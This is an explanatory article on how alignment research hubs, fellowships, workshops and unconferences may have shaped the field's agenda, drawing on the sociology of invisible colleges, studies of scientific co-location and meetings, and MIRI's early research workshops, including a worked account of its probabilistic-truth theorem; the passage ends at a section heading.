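# How residencies, hubs and unconferences have shaped the agenda of alignment research

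## Alignment research and the gatherings where it is done

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend, especially as the systems become very capable. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. Alignment research grew up largely outside universities. Researchers met in a few shared offices, invited workshops, mentored fellowships and participant-run meetings, many of them in or near Berkeley, California. A research agenda here means a set of problems, with preferred methods, that a group treats as the ones worth working on. How far these places and meetings shaped the field's agendas is disputed.

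### A field without a list of problems

The field began with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. A few academics then brought the subject to a wider audience, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a history by the AI news outlet Transformer. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that pursues a trivial goal so thoroughly that it causes disaster. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

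A newcomer to chemistry can learn the open problems from textbooks, review articles and a supervisor. Early alignment researchers had none of these, and the systems they worried about did not exist. No experiment could show which failure mattered most, so the choice of problem depended on a guess about what advanced AI would look like. Researchers who expected an ideal reasoner built from explicit principles had reason to work on logic and decision theory, while those who expected larger neural networks had reason to study how networks learn from human ratings, which requires different training.

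Universities could not settle the matter either, because most academics ignored it. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) judge that a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, then working at technology companies and universities, did much to set an early technical agenda. They found no consensus, however, on what makes a topic AI safety research. They would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they observe that people in the field often reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Where people draw the boundary affects what researchers read, whom they collaborate with and which results they take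 seriously.

Today's topics are more concrete. Some researchers train models on human judgements of their answers. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A third group studies scalable oversight, which means supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell which side defended its answer better.

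### Who does the work and who pays

Teams inside AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a large part of alignment research. Nonprofits (Redwood Research, Apollo Research), university groups and independent researchers on grants do the rest. Company staff have the best access to the strongest models, but they give up some freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before publication, and said this process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on".

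The field is small. In 2025 the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, forecasting and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These estimates come from adding up the staff of organisations that work on safety, about 70 of which do technical work. They leave out researchers in ordinary computer science departments who don't call their work AI safety, and probably many researchers in China.

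Published research has grown faster than the field's headcount. At the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of all accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 per cent, and the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the category's boundaries are imprecise. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had backing from a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 out of 954 in 2026. People who pass through the field's own offices and fellowships have therefore become a minority of those who publish on safety at these conferences. They also write many blog posts, reports and preprints, which this count leaves out.

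Government agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, and most nonprofits rely on donations. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, put the funder's spending on groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205m since January 2024. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. With funding this concentrated, researchers who never meet could still end up working on the same problems because they write proposals for the same funder.

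Many of the donors and researchers come from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. They began largely with causes such as malaria nets, took up the risk of human extinction from AI earlier than other donors, and now provide most of the funding for AI safety. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Alignment researchers publish and argue on its main forum, LessWrong, often instead of submitting to a journal. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires more than a job in alignment and admits people who have won the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

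The attraction of this arrangement is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A less flattering explanation emerged when Krueger asked alignment researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

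### Hubs, fellowships, residencies, workshops and unconferences

A hub is a shared office, campus or city where people from several alignment organisations work side by side. One example is Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley whose operators also run LessWrong. Each organisation brings its own research problems to a hub, but the operator decides who gets a desk or a room.

A fellowship pays a newcomer a stipend to do research under a mentor for some weeks or months, usually in one place. MATS is the best-known example. The mentor generally proposes topics and the fellow picks or adapts one, so the programme's staff influence the agenda mainly by choosing mentors.

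A residency is nearly the same as a fellowship, and many people use the two words interchangeably, though "residency" emphasises the place. A resident might be a physicist who spends three months at an alignment organisation to find out whether anything in statistical mechanics is useful there. Residents often have more say over their topic than fellows do, as long as the host thinks the topic is worth hosting.

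A workshop lasts from a day to about a week, and the organisers choose its subject and usually its guests. MIRI, for example, invited mathematicians to spend several days on open problems that its staff had written down.

At an unconference, the participants propose and choose the programme. Someone writes "What would count as evidence that a model is deceiving us?" on a card and pins it to a grid of rooms and hours, and whoever is curious turns up. But the organisers chose the participants, or at least wrote the announcement that drew them, as they do in every other format. Because the people are chosen before the problems, it is hard to tell afterwards which choice shaped the agenda.

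### Invisible colleges

Sociologists of science have studied groups of this kind since the 1960s. Merton and Garfield note in *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* that Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, borrowed the term "invisible college" from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. It means an informal network of researchers at different institutions who share unpublished work and judge what matters. In his 1963 book, Price put the upper limit of such a network at around a hundred people, about as many as can keep up with one another in person. Members sent each other drafts long before publication and travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools. After a few years of this, Price wrote, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" in the field (quoted in Harvey, 2012, *Social Research Glossary*). Members were more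 loyal to the group than to their employers.

Price also examined which papers cite which, and found that recent papers form clumps, with many citations within each clump and few between clumps. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) reports that a typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. Output within a field was very uneven, with roughly the square root of the number of authors producing half of the literature. By this rule of thumb, about 1,000 of a million scientists would write half of all papers, and in a field of 600 people, about 25 would write half of that field's papers.

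The sociologist Diana Crane then asked how such a core affects everyone else. For her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972), she studied 102 authors in a branch of mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, combining their publication records with questionnaires. In each area, a few scientists had recruited and influenced many of the others. Her earlier survey of people who had published on a single problem found that a tie to even one highly productive scientist was enough to bring a less productive colleague into a large network of influence. But respondents named contacts outside the area as often as contacts inside it.

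*La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, by Crane-Hervé (the same Diana Crane) and Lécuyer (1969), examined 25 years of publications on one problem in sociology. It reported that about a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of the researchers had published. The ideas that spread furthest seem to have done so through personal influence, and they needed to be associated with highly visible scientists. In the last decade of activity, researchers produced and accepted fewer new ideas. If alignment research has followed this pattern, the few people who were there first, and those who happened to be in the room with them, will have had a disproportionate influence on the agenda.

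Crane thought such networks were mostly healthy. In her view they stay open to ideas from neighbouring fields, unlike "schools", whose members accept a leader's system uncritically and shut out criticism, much as a religious sect does. Price was less optimistic. He warned, in a passage reproduced in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), that invisible colleges tend to reinforce their own power, and that science could lose strength in fields and countries that have no such travelling circuit.

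This research maps who talks to whom, which establishes that a network exists but leaves open whether anyone in it switched research problems because of those conversations. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, described her model as in a sense "highly speculative" and conceded that the early studies dealt with how scientists communicate and much less with what they communicate. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had made the same complaint in his review of her book, saying that it contained almost nothing about the intellectual content of the specialties. Harvey adds that the approach cannot explain why a group takes up one idea and drops another.

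### The phage group

In one historical case, the physicist Max Delbrück gathered physicists and biologists in the United States in the 1940s to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to learn what a gene is by finding out how infection by a single particle could release about 200 particles half an hour later. Their work became one of the foundations of molecular biology.

At first most researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so one laboratory's results were hard to compare with another's. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* calls a "phage treaty". The parties agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and this allowed them to combine their findings.

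The next year Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, New York. It ran for 26 years and taught well over 400 students, from young postdoctoral researchers to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in elementary mathematics because Delbrück wanted to make biology quantitative. Regular meetings followed. Eight people attended the first, in 1947, and the annual meetings at Cold Spring Harbor later drew hundreds.

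In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to build a general account of how specialties form. At first, a few scientists come to see a problem in a similar way, perhaps without knowing each other. They begin to talk and collaborate in twos and threes. Then clusters of colleagues and students form at one or a few institutions, acquire a name and become conscious of themselves as a group. Finally, the students find posts elsewhere, and the work becomes an ordinary specialty with regular training and recruitment. Most groups never get that far. On Harvey's reading of Mullins, those that do need a research programme, an organising leader, a training centre and money, but Mullins never analysed where the money comes from. Harvey also notes that only a few unsystematic illustrations support applying the scheme beyond the phage group.

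Standardising on seven phages had drawbacks. They were less varied than the number suggests, because T2, T4 and T6 are so closely related that researchers discussed them as a single entity, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*. *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* explains that T1 got the least attention, probably because it survives drying and often destroys laboratory cultures. All seven kill the cells they infect, so they could not be used to study lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a living bacterium. André Lwoff took up that problem at the Pasteur Institute in Paris around 1949. Communication between researchers was also limited. The retrospective *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* credits the revolution in molecular biology to two groups, Delbrück's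 and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg, but says they "hardly exchanged information".

The treaty fairly clearly changed at least the materials people worked with, because researchers who already had their own viruses put them aside for the common set. The course's effect is harder to judge. Of some 130 students in its first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, but people who chose a summer course on bacterial viruses were already interested in the subject. Delbrück's biographer claims only that this initial interest "must at least have been confirmed". Without knowing what similar people who stayed at home went on to do, one cannot say how many of the 30 would have entered the field anyway.

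Alignment research poses the same difficulty, with more money involved. Transformer has raised the concern that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities. That may be true, but people who had read the same essays on LessWrong, applied to the same funder and wanted access to the same companies' models might have chosen the same problems even if they had lived in different towns. It is therefore hard to tell whether the offices, workshops and fellowships changed which problems people chose or mainly gathered people who had already chosen them.

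## What co-location and meetings do to research in other sciences

Economists who study science also struggle to separate the effect of a place from people's reasons for being there. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, quotes the Nobel laureate Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics and probability models. Then he got an office near Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations moved his interests towards "more straight economics". But simply comparing neighbours with everyone else mixes the effect of proximity with the effect of whatever led a department to put them side by side. A few studies avoid this problem because an asbestos ban, a hurricane or a random draw determined who met whom.

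### Finding a collaborator and working with one

Distance makes joint research harder in two ways. Finding a collaborator or learning what someone is working on takes more time and effort. Once a project exists, it is also harder for the partners to meet, coordinate, check each other's work and explain complicated things to one another. A shared building reduces both difficulties, so either could explain why neighbours collaborate more.

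The two explanations predict different outcomes when neighbouring labs move apart. The labs still know about each other's work, so their collaboration should continue if proximity mattered mainly because it helped them find each other. Joint work should decline after the move if proximity mattered mainly because it made that work easier to carry out.

Catalini tested this on the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate public body was put in charge of clearing the campus. From 1997 it moved labs in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for where they wanted to go. Catalini traced each lab's location year by year and matched the locations to 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs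 that had shared one. He compared each pair with itself before and after, so lasting features of the pair, such as a common discipline, could not explain the result.

Sharing a building made two labs 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. The gain was about 1.5 percentage points, because collaboration between labs was rare to start with (0.4 per cent of pairs in any year), and it did not appear until two years or more after a move. Separating labs had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. This pattern fits much better with the idea that sharing a building helps labs find collaborators than with the idea that it makes joint work easier to carry out.

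The moves were not random, and an influential lab might have lobbied for a place beside a partner it already had in mind. But collaboration did not start rising before the moves, as it should have if many labs had done this. Catalini's data cover only published papers. His dates for the moves are also imprecise, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

If proximity works by introducing people, it should matter most for labs that would not otherwise have heard of each other. Catalini therefore split the pairs by how much their keywords and references had overlapped before the moves. Pairs with little overlap collaborated more once they shared a building, while pairs with a lot of overlap showed no clear gain, presumably because they already read the same journals and went to the same conferences. Some of these similar pairs also seem to have collaborated less after separation,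 which would make sense if their joint projects were worth doing only when meeting was easy. The contrast between the two groups is suggestive at best, because both estimates are noisy and the difference could be chance.

How easily partners can work together shows more clearly in the quality of their papers. Among pairs that collaborated, those sharing a building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, and their results varied more. Catalini attributes this to easier meetings, which let partners put more effort into a good idea but also tempt them to pursue a weak one. The most cited papers came mainly from pairs that had previously had little in common.

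Evidence from longer distances points the same way as the campus moves. What's New Under the Sun's *Proximity*, a review of this literature, describes a study of citations between mathematicians. Mathematicians cite colleagues who live nearby more often, but about half of this effect disappears after accounting for who has worked or studied with whom. In data from the early 2000s onwards, distance makes no difference among people with the same social ties. Most of those ties began in the same department or graduate school. This evidence is weaker than that from the Paris moves because the mathematicians' ties were not randomly assigned.

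For alignment research, these findings suggest that a hub's influence could outlast a stay there. Someone who spent six months in Berkeley and then went home to Prague may keep working with the people they met. The findings also suggest that a hub should make less difference to two people who already read each other's posts on LessWrong, who resemble the Jussieu pairs with low search costs. The effect should be larger for outsiders, such as a neuroscientist who has never heard of most people in the building.

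### What a short meeting can start

Few alignment gatherings last the two years that the Jussieu labs needed. The best evidence on brief contact is an experiment at Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals. *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment, which was built into a real grant competition. To compete for one of up to 15 grants of $50,000 for work on medical imaging, researchers first had to attend an evening symposium. Over three nights, 402 people came. After a half-hour introduction, each person was randomly assigned to one of four rooms and spent 90 minutes there with a few dozen others. Half of the room stood beside posters of their ideas while the rest walked round, and then they swapped.

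Afterwards everyone received a list of all attendees, so people in different rooms could still find each other. Even so, 0.28 per cent of pairs from the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs from different rooms. The increase was larger among people who worked in the same clinical area and among those who had published together before. But two-thirds of the applications named only one symposium attendee.

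A joint application due in five weeks commits people to little. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed 306 of the participants for another six years, all of whom had worn electronic badges that recorded whom they faced and for how long. On average, pairs from the same room published no more papers together than pairs from different rooms. Pairs who talked and whose clinical fields partly overlapped published about 1.2 extra joint papers, but the plausible range is from slightly below zero to about 2.6, and such pairs made up only 1.9 per cent of the sample. Pairs from exactly the same field published about one paper fewer together if they had talked. An evening can evidently change whom people apply with the next month, but its effect on lasting collaboration is close to zero on average and depends on who is in the room.

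In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled a much larger meeting, with about 3,000 presenters, less than 48 hours before it was due to start in New Orleans, because of Hurricane Isaac. The programme had already appeared and showed who would have been there. To test the meeting's effect on collaboration, Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, compared these people with participants in earlier years and with those at a similar conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every year. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. Collaborations between institutions fell, while people at the same university were about as likely to write together as before.

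The scheduled participants did not clearly publish less as a result, and some seem to have found other co-authors. Hiring could also have affected the result, because American political science departments hold preliminary job interviews at the meeting, and these were lost along with the panels. But Campos and colleagues found that the year's job candidates got academic posts at the usual rate. Hiring is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though some candidates may have joined departments that suited them less.

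Gordon Research Conferences are closer to an invited alignment workshop than the Harvard evening or a conference of thousands. Organisers select about 80 to 150 scientists from applicants to spend a week at a remote site on a single topic. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, matched 1,254 people who had attended 15 such conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995 with biologists who had similar interests and publication records but had not attended. Over the whole sample, attendance had no significant effect on collaboration between attendees. When they split the sample, collaboration rose by 19.5 per cent among people who had already worked with another attendee, and by 9.4 per cent among those who had not.

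These figures are less reliable than those from Harvard and New Orleans because the biologists chose to attend. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from a scientist's distance from the venue, years of experience and similarity to the typical participant. The correction works only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance. That seems unlikely for experience, since younger scientists have reasons to look for new partners whether or not they attend. The correction is also alarmingly large. Before it, attendance appeared to increase collaboration more than tenfold among people with no earlier ties, compared with 9.4 per cent after the correction.

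Repeated short meetings may do more than single ones. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies scientists who served together on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, using differences in when they served. Pairs who had sat on a panel together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. If a workshop invites many of the same guests every year, its influence would probably build up in a similar way.

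### Whether contact changes the topic

People who meet at a workshop can write a paper together without changing what either of them works on. To see whether proximity changed labs' research topics, Catalini compared their keywords and reference lists, excluding papers they had written together. Five years or more after becoming neighbours, two labs were 20 per cent more similar in the literature they cited. Labs that separated became less similar, even though in the two years before the move they had cited more of the same work than other pairs. Collaboration survived separation more easily than this similarity did, so two labs could keep working together while the rest of their research diverged.

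Whether co-location narrows a field depends on who the neighbours are. If a physics lab moves in next to a chemistry lab, each may become more like its neighbour and less like the rest of its own discipline, and the campus as a whole could end up more varied. The moves at Jussieu brought labs from different subfields closer together, whereas most tenants of an alignment hub already work on the same broad subject and many have read the same things. Convergence between neighbours at a hub is therefore more likely to reduce variety. Putting strangers together also doesn't guarantee that they mix. During the relocations, labs on the whole did more of their work internally and started fewer projects with labs that were new to them.

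The Harvard experiment suggests that even one evening can shift research towards a meeting's theme. Imaging journals published 21 per cent of the joint work by pairs from the same room, against 6 per cent for pairs from different rooms. Scientists also picked up subjects from one another. Lane and colleagues counted the standard medical keywords that one scientist had used before the symposium and another began to use afterwards. Among pairs with a moderate overlap in interests, talking raised the share of later keywords acquired in this way from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. That is about six keywords per scientist, roughly the number attached to a single paper. Pairs whose interests overlapped very little or heavily gained nothing measurable.

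People from the same clinical field, by contrast, cited each other less after talking. Lane and colleagues attribute this to competition, because someone who learns that a rival is doing nearly the same work has a reason to distance their own work from it. The size of this effect is doubtful, since their statistical model predicts a negative number of citations between such pairs, which is impossible. Still, the idea is plausible, and it would apply to alignment too. Two researchers who discover over lunch that they are writing the same paper may well agree that one of them should do something else, in which case sharing an office leads to more varied research than working in separate ones.

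Campos and colleagues studied a different kind of narrowness among political scientists, in who works with whom. They measured clustering, which is high when a person's co-authors have often written with one another, as in a clique. People who missed the 2012 meeting ended up in somewhat tighter cliques than they otherwise would have, which suggests that conferences loosen them. The evidence is moderate at best. If conferences had no effect, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of seeing a difference this large in the full sample. The result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only after excluding people who had gone to both conferences.

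Working with people outside one's usual circle does not necessarily widen the range of subjects. In the main analysis, the meeting roughly doubled the chance of writing with someone who presented under the same theme, and had no clear effect on collaboration across themes. Political scientists therefore seem to have met people from other universities who already shared their interests. This is uncertain, because the difference between collaboration within and across themes disappears when the analysis is limited to participants who were certainly due in New Orleans (those who were chairing, discussing or presenting alone).

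Evidence from Gordon conferences also doesn't settle whether meetings change what scientists study. Attendees whose earlier work was closest to the conference average went on to publish more on its themes, but this compares attendees only with each other, and people with those interests would probably have continued in that direction anyway. In one of Chai and Freeman's interviews with 18 life scientists, a molecular biologist in Britain described a theory that the group lacked confidence in until a visitor from Harvard gave a talk on something completely different, which made the theory seem worth a few experiments. In this case a meeting affected which idea somebody pursued, but the idea already existed.

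Long co-location seems to draw people's topics together, while short meetings can connect groups that would otherwise stay apart. This contrast is only rough, because Catalini measured topics, Campos and colleagues measured cliques, and the Harvard results show that an evening can have some influence on topics too. It still seems a reasonable working expectation for alignment research. A year in a shared office should make people more alike in what they read and cite, while a weekend should mostly change who knows whom, unless the organisers have chosen a theme and attached money to it, as Harvard did.

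### Four tests for the alignment cases

No outside event, such as a hurricane or an asbestos ban, has sorted alignment researchers into groups that can be compared. One can still ask the same four questions of each gathering and see how many can be answered.

The Harvard organisers chose imaging as the topic before they invited anyone. If every participant had then taken up imaging, the grant would have been a better explanation than the conversations. The effect of talking can be seen only by comparing the rooms. When a mentor or funder picks the topic of an alignment programme in advance, the programme does shape the agenda, but being in one place may have little to do with it, because the mentor or funder could have emailed the same list of problems.

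To see whether an event changed people's research, one can compare what they worked on before and after it. Participants' recollections, like Solow's, are interesting but easy to tidy up in hindsight. Dated papers, blog posts and application forms are better evidence, especially if one excludes work written jointly at the event, as Catalini excluded joint papers. At Jussieu the change took years, so a survey at the end of a workshop would miss an effect of that kind. If a participant publishes a finished proposal a week after arriving, they probably did most of the thinking before they came.

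Nobody compared the people who took the phage course with similar scientists who did not. Chai and Freeman had planned to compare scientists who attended a Gordon conference with accepted applicants who did not come, but the conference manager's privacy concerns prevented it. Alignment programmes hold the same kind of information about applicants who narrowly missed a place, or who accepted one and then couldn't travel. If those people moved to the same problems as the participants at the same time, the programme probably did not cause the move.

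The effect of working or meeting in person is hard to separate from other changes that happen at the same time. Even in the simple case of the political scientists, they lost a job market along with their panels. An alignment fellowship may provide a stipend, computing power, a well-known mentor and access to a company's models along with a desk. And when a company releases a model with a new ability, researchers in Berkeley and London can take up the same question within days without having spoken to each other. The most informative comparison is therefore with people who got the money and model access but worked elsewhere.

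## MIRI's research workshops and the agent foundations agenda

For most of its first twelve years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more persuading than research. It published essays and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In November 2012, Yudkowsky spent a week in Berkeley working on a paradox in logic with Paul Christiano, who was at the university there, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and they produced a theorem. Early the next year MIRI dropped most of its outreach and organized its work around similar meetings. By the end of 2014 it had a written agenda, which it later named agent foundations. The agenda covered mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal reasoning agent is and how people could make one trustworthy.

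### Problems that fit into a week

When MIRI (2013) announced its change to mathematics, it said that good research on strategy was hard to buy, because few people had the background and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. The philosophical problems, such as how to work out what humanity would want on reflection, were too confusing to state precisely. A mathematician, by contrast, could quickly grasp a well-posed problem and might enjoy it without sharing MIRI's views on AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop also cost only about $5,000, so MIRI could try out many people before hiring any.

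These reasons favoured some problems over others before any guests arrived. MIRI hoped that the philosophical questions would one day become mathematical, but it could only give week-long visitors questions that were already mathematical.

MIRI held five workshops in 2013, four in Berkeley and one in Oxford. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers took part, nearly all under 30, and only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. Many came through an application form, which brought in 227 serious applications that year. MIRI judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, which the participants then worked on together.

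The April workshop was the broadest. Twelve people attended, though only five stayed for all three weeks, and they tried as many problems as they could to find out where they could make progress. Three lines of work went best: Christiano's probabilistic approach to truth, Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and Benya Fallenstein's approach to AI systems that rewrite themselves. The later workshops were shorter and narrower. The September workshop built on LaVictoire's result, while the other three returned to logic and self-reference. MIRI drew up the list of problems, but the April results helped decide which of them got more attention.

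MIRI also recruited researchers from its workshops. MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein, who had attended four of them, and Nate Soares, who had attended the one in December 2013 while working at Google. Four more research fellows joined in 2015. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists three of them (LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch) as participants in the April 2013 workshop and the fourth, Scott Garrabrant, as a participant in a May 2015 workshop on decision theory. By the end of that year, everyone on the six-person research team except Yudkowsky had joined after attending a workshop.

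Local groups copied the format. In 2014 Garrabrant, Abram Demski and some friends in Los Angeles began holding their own small workshops, and MIRI suggested calling them MIRIx, by analogy with TEDx. MIRI then paid the expenses of similar groups elsewhere, from Prague to Canberra, and sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. It told organisers that a meeting could be as simple as friends reading its papers together over snacks, and it hoped to recruit staff from these groups. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a meeting where four people went through three papers on reasoning about logic with probabilities. Its author, Sam Eisenstat, attended the decision theory workshop three months later. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture there, and Eisenstat later disproved both the original and a revised version.

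MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme for people with less preparation, together with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit it had spun off to teach reasoning skills. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes 16 days with 14 participants, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors. After a four-day retreat, they had a two-day course in MIRI's agenda, three days of joint research and three days of other activities, including forecasting practice. With only three days for research, straight after a course on MIRI's agenda, participants had little room to pursue their own topics. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the previous year's programme.

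### A way round Tarski's theorem

The theorem from the first workshop, which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote up as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", shows what sort of problem suited these meetings. It concerns an obstacle that the logician Alfred Tarski described in the 1930s. A language rich enough for arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by numbering them. If the language also had a predicate True that held for the numbers of its true sentences and no others, one could construct a sentence G equivalent to "True('G') does not hold", where 'G' is the number of G. G would then be true exactly when it was false, so Tarski concluded that no such language can define its own truth.

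Logicians usually respond to such paradoxes by discussing the truth of one language in a second, richer language, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. Neither response suited MIRI, which wanted to understand systems that reason about their own reasoning. In the draft, excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four complained that the second response leaves many interesting sentences undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed using probabilities instead of truth values.

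The steps are easiest to follow in Soares's *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* (2013). Let P be a function that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if there is some way of distributing weight over the possible models of the language (roughly, the ways the world could be) such that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Contradictions then get 0 and tautologies get 1. Now add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities, including their own. Ideally P would be exactly right about itself. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, one would want

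a < P(φ) < b ⇔ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, the probability of φ lies between a and b exactly when P gives probability 1 to the sentence that expresses this.

No coherent P can satisfy this, so Tarski's obstacle returns. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then P must give probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". But that is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') < 1" also has probability 1, and the requirement, read from right to left, implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

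The way out is to keep only the left-to-right half, which is the weakened reflection principle:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 0.3 shows how the weakened principle avoids contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "P('G') > 0.3", which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "P('G') < 0.3", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3, which is consistent with the weakened principle. P gives probability 1 to this value lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any smaller interval around 0.3, but it cannot give probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to the value being slightly below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to its being 0.3 or slightly above. The contradiction depended on P assigning probabilities to its own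 values with perfect precision, which is all the weakened principle gives up.

It remains to show that such a P exists. The proof starts with the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms of some background theory, such as ordinary set theory. Each function Q in the set is assigned a collection of the functions in the set that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b" whenever Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. The proof needs a function that belongs to its own collection, because that function describes itself correctly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if the set and the collections meet certain conditions, which include that mixing two members gives another member and that correct descriptions stay correct in the limit. The second of these conditions depends on the strict inequalities. If a sequence of functions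 converges to Q, and Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on the functions in the sequence also give φ a value between a and b. Functions that describe them correctly give this fact probability 1, and so does any limit of those descriptions. With "less than or equal to" the argument would fail, because a sequence can approach 0.3 from above and satisfy "at most 0.3" only at the limit.

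The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute one. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle. Later work at MIRI tightened these limits. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P cannot assign any positive probability to a version of that statement combined with P's own coherence. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that any P of this kind assigns all its probability to non-standard models, which contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones.

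MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the idea and a series of workshops with its development. Christiano arrived at one week-long workshop planning to use a fixed-point theorem, according to a participant's account from the following March. The group then spent the week proving that version after version either failed or would not help a self-modifying AI, and found one that looked workable a day after the meeting was due to end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already spent part of the summer of 2009 on a closely related problem. The problem and the first idea therefore predated the workshop, which contributed several days of concentrated attempts to break the idea. MIRI put the draft online in March 2013, and a reader noticed that a missing prime symbol had made the main theorem trivial as stated, though the proof was sound. Participants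 at the April workshop then improved the reflection principle.

### From tiling agents to logical induction

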